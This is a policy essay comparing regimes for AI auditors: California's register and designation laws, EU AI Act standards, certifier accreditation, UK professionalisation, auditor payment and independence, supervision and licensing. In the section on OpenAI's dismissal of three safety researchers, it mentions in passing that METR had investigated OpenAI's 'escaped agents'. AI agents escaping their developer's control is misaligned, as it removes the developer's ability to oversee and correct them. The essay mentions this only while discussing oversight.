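On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of them. Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The table compares the enacted texts, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

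| | AB 1405: the register | SB 813: the designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law | Nobody |
| Main date | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | State must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Audit method | "Widely recognized industry standards", where suitable ones exist | Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods |
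| Payment by the auditee | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not if it depends on the result |
| Reporting | A report to the auditee on each audit | A yearly report to the state on methods, governance and funding |

To register under AB 1405, each auditor must file its operating procedure, name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Auditors may black out trade secrets, but outsiders should still find it easier to compare auditors' methods than they do now. Registration doesn't test competence, and the state must say on its website that it isn't an endorsement.

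An auditor may not assess a system or control that it materially designed. Anyone who, as an employee of the auditee, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the auditee while working on the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the auditee for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law has no such waiting period, so an auditor can seek a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession.

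Auditors must describe the limitations of each audit, including gaps in their evidence and access, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. If someone reports misconduct, the state may investigate and remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The law doesn't require officials to recheck any audits without a complaint, and New York missed many problems because it relied on complaints.

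Early versions of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave the developer of a certified model a defence in injury lawsuits. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations opposed that version. The final law contains neither the defence nor the commission, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

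Dropping the legal defence removed the danger that a lenient certificate could have helped to defeat an injured person's claim. But without the commission, two designated organisations could test the same model in ways that nobody can compare, even though the state will decide who counts as an expert. Working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help to identify standards, so the state may still be able to reduce these differences.

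Neither law requires any company to have an audit. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement, according to CIO Dive.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help decide who receives benefits. It states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities assume it meets the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. A company may ignore the standard but must then show compliance in another way.

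Because the same standards have to cover exam marking, hiring and border control, they can't contain one threshold for everything. Article 9 of the act requires companies to test each system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand to suit its purpose. A supplier of a welfare-fraud model might set a limit of 1.25 on the ratio between two groups. A general standard could specify how to justify and record that choice, but not whether 1.25 is low enough.

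This leaves sensible room for differences between systems, but for most high-risk uses the supplier may also assess its own compliance. The supplier can then choose the threshold, run the test and declare that the system passed. Outside assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed them. For the other systems, a standard for particular uses, like a Common Criteria profile, could set the threshold that the general standards leave open.

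The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the change had become law. Duties for systems such as hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

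The delay spares companies from guessing what the standards will require, but people who apply for jobs or benefits must wait another 16 months for the act's protection. Slow work on a standard can also postpone the duties of the companies that help to write it. There is no evidence that any company delayed the work on purpose, but Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

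Standards bodies earn money by selling the finished texts, which has also made access a problem. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them for free can outweigh copyright. A claimant who wants to challenge a welfare model should be able to read the standards without paying.

### Who checks the certifiers?

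An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can check that firms issuing certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 are competent and impartial. It can check them against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI, such as what a certifier's auditors need to know.

The general standard already bars certifiers from selling advice on the management systems they certify. People who have given a client such advice should normally wait two years before auditing that client. These limits are stricter than California's, but they don't bind a firm that only tests individual tools.

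UKAS is developing accreditation for certifiers that work with ISO/IEC 42001. Until it is in place, a buyer can't assume that anyone has checked a certifier's competence. The same organisations also have several roles. BSI, for example, publishes standards, sells certificates and offers a service that tests algorithms and datasets. This gives it useful experience, but also a commercial reason to favour standards that create demand for certificates.

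### Why the UK started with individuals

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes they use (such as bias audits), or accredit whole firms.

Certified processes would make audits more consistent and help customers know what to expect. But firms often combine processes to suit a client, and best practice is still changing, so a certificate could tie them to an outdated method. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The UK government cited a 2021 survey that found approval under Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and that many firms stayed away because of the cost. Accrediting whole firms seemed premature because there were few standards to accredit them against, and their services varied too much for one set of requirements.

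The government therefore thought professionalisation was the most promising option for now. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) uses this term for training and certification, and sometimes also for codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. But the government thought it was too early for a regulated profession with compulsory standards. It was not yet clear which skills an AI auditor needs. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society, and that firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

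Starting with skills makes sense because a good auditor can learn a new test when the old one becomes outdated. But qualifications don't make a bad metric valid or protect auditors from pressure when their employer depends on one large client. Arthur Andersen's staff, for example, were qualified accountants, and they still approved Enron's accounts.

The government and BCS launched a consortium in June 2026 with an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members as BCS, UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes AI auditing as the likely starting point for a future certification scheme.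 According to techUK's *One year on*, the code of ethics, the skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need were still under way a year after the roadmap.

BCS's chief executive wants the consortium to lead to "world-class registrations and certifications", which professional bodies such as BCS sell. The Ada Lovelace Institute does research in the public interest, but none of the founding members specifically represents people harmed by AI systems. Those people should have a say before the code of ethics is final.

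### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

SB 813 stops a company from paying more for a good result, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The choice of auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that three firms interpret a vague criterion differently, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline system. A company that must accept the first firm has a 30% chance of passing. If it can sound out all three and hire one that is willing to pass the system, its chance is

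1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, or 66%.

Disclosure would reduce this advantage. When a company listed on a US stock exchange changes its financial auditor, it has to report any recent disagreements between them, and the departing auditor says publicly whether that account is correct. Under a similar rule for online platforms, readers would have learned much more about why X replaced FTI after a critical audit.

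The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Some plants chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

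The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also easier than repeating a test of an AI model that may have changed since the audit. But the result is strong evidence that independence depends on how an audit is organised, and that companies behave differently when they expect an honest report. A regulator could adapt this design by collecting a levy from AI developers and assigning auditors from an approved list. It would need enough qualified auditors and a way to exclude those who had worked for a rival of the developer being audited.

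Auditors face a further conflict when they also sell advice to the company they audit. California's ban on auditing one's own work doesn't clearly stop a firm from earning millions as a consultant to one part of a company while it audits another. The firm would have to decide whether that relationship could reasonably impair its judgement. The EU's rules for financial auditors are more exact. They forbid many services to listed clients and cap yearly fees for the rest at 70% of the average yearly audit fee over three years.

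### A supervisor for auditors

After the Enron scandal, the United States stopped relying on accountants to police themselves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) proposed a similar board for algorithmic audits.

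A supervisor can check an auditor without repeating every audit. Suppose an auditor completes 40 audits a year, 10 of them carelessly. If the supervisor rechecks five at random, and a recheck always reveals careless work, the supervisor has a 78% chance of finding at least one careless audit. The auditor can't know which audits the supervisor will recheck, so it has a reason to take care with all of them.

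The PCAOB's record also shows the limits of supervision. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the overall rate is probably lower, but this is still a poor result two decades after the board began work. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after staff used stolen lists of upcoming inspections to revise their audit files. Some of those involved had previously worked for the board.

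A supervisor of AI auditors would face the same temptations and would also have to compete with the high salaries AI companies pay. It would need access to the systems as well as the auditors' files, since a well-kept file can describe a test that never took place. Even so, a supervisor that can choose what to inspect is a clear improvement on California's register, where officials wait for complaints.

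### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on the audited organization's staff, who know which documents exist and which problems worry their colleagues. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

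Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that had investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI denies punishing them for their views and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

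Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company had authorised. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But other employees may now be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator, and that uncertainty can weaken an audit whoever is right.

California's laws don't protect a company's employees who answer an outside auditor's questions. AB 1405 protects an auditor's own employees who report the auditor's misconduct. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have developers give reasonable answers to an evaluator's relevant questions and would let evaluators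 publish concerns about a developer's conduct during the review.

An audit standard could require a written agreement before work starts. The agreement would list the topics that staff may discuss with auditors, provide a secure channel for confidential material and forbid retaliation against anyone who follows it. Auditors would have the right to speak to staff without a manager present. If the company later dismissed someone who had helped the audit, an independent person could check the reasons. This would protect honest employees and give the company a clear rule to enforce against leaks.

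### The case against licensing

Requiring auditors to have a licence would be the simplest way to keep out bad ones, but the cost could also keep out small specialist firms. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fees from 100 auditors had to cover that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could easily pay this, but a three-person firm that specialises in speech impairments might give up. The enacted law differs from the 2025 version and doesn't require fees to cover the whole cost.

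Licences could also reduce the number of auditors when there are already too few. British firms told the government that they struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance. A licensing exam might improve the average auditor, but only if the examiners know what to test. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to compulsory audits, arguing partly that the field lacks comprehensive standards and enough resources, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). Its members might have to pay for such audits, so it also has an interest in opposing them, but the UK government reached similar conclusions about the market.

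The strongest reason for caution about licensing auditors is that some of the most valuable audits came from people who probably would not have held a licence. Journalists tested COMPAS, and Buolamwini was a graduate student when she measured the errors of facial analysis products. A company that disliked such findings could threaten an unlicensed researcher with legal action.

AB 1405 mostly avoids this problem because it covers audits of internal controls that companies need for legal compliance, which outsiders seldom see. But the ban on unregistered audits has no explicit exception for academics or non-profits invited to examine those controls without pay. The state could add one when it writes the regulations.

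Many who call for registration or accreditation would profit from it. BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues work, backed California's register in 2025 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, on the company's own website). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the case for audits with a survey by KPMG, which sells such audits. In the survey, 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. The accountancy body ICAEW argues in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that the existing standard ISAE 3000 can apply to AI, which would suit its members, though it accepts that auditors may need further guidance.

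Auditors' support for licensing is weak evidence that a licence would make audits better, as opposed to scarcer and more expensive, because auditors stand to gain from it. Their arguments may still be right, since they know better than most how easily a careless competitor can undercut them. A legislature should ask for independent evidence, such as whether licensed auditors find more of the faults planted in a test system than unlicensed ones do.

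The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) sets conditions that depend less on who holds a licence. Its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a standard or a defined set of expectations. In its 2025 report, CDT argued that no single scope or degree of independence suits every purpose, so assessments need to fit their goals. A company's own engineers may be the right people to look for early faults, but an audit used to satisfy the law needs an auditor independent enough to fail the company.

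A standard could therefore require registration, strict independence rules and random inspections only for audits that the law requires. Small audit firms could pay a reduced registration fee and work under supervision until they had a track record. Journalists, academics and campaigners could test a system from outside and publish their findings without permission, and the supervisor could use those findings to decide which legally required audits to inspect.
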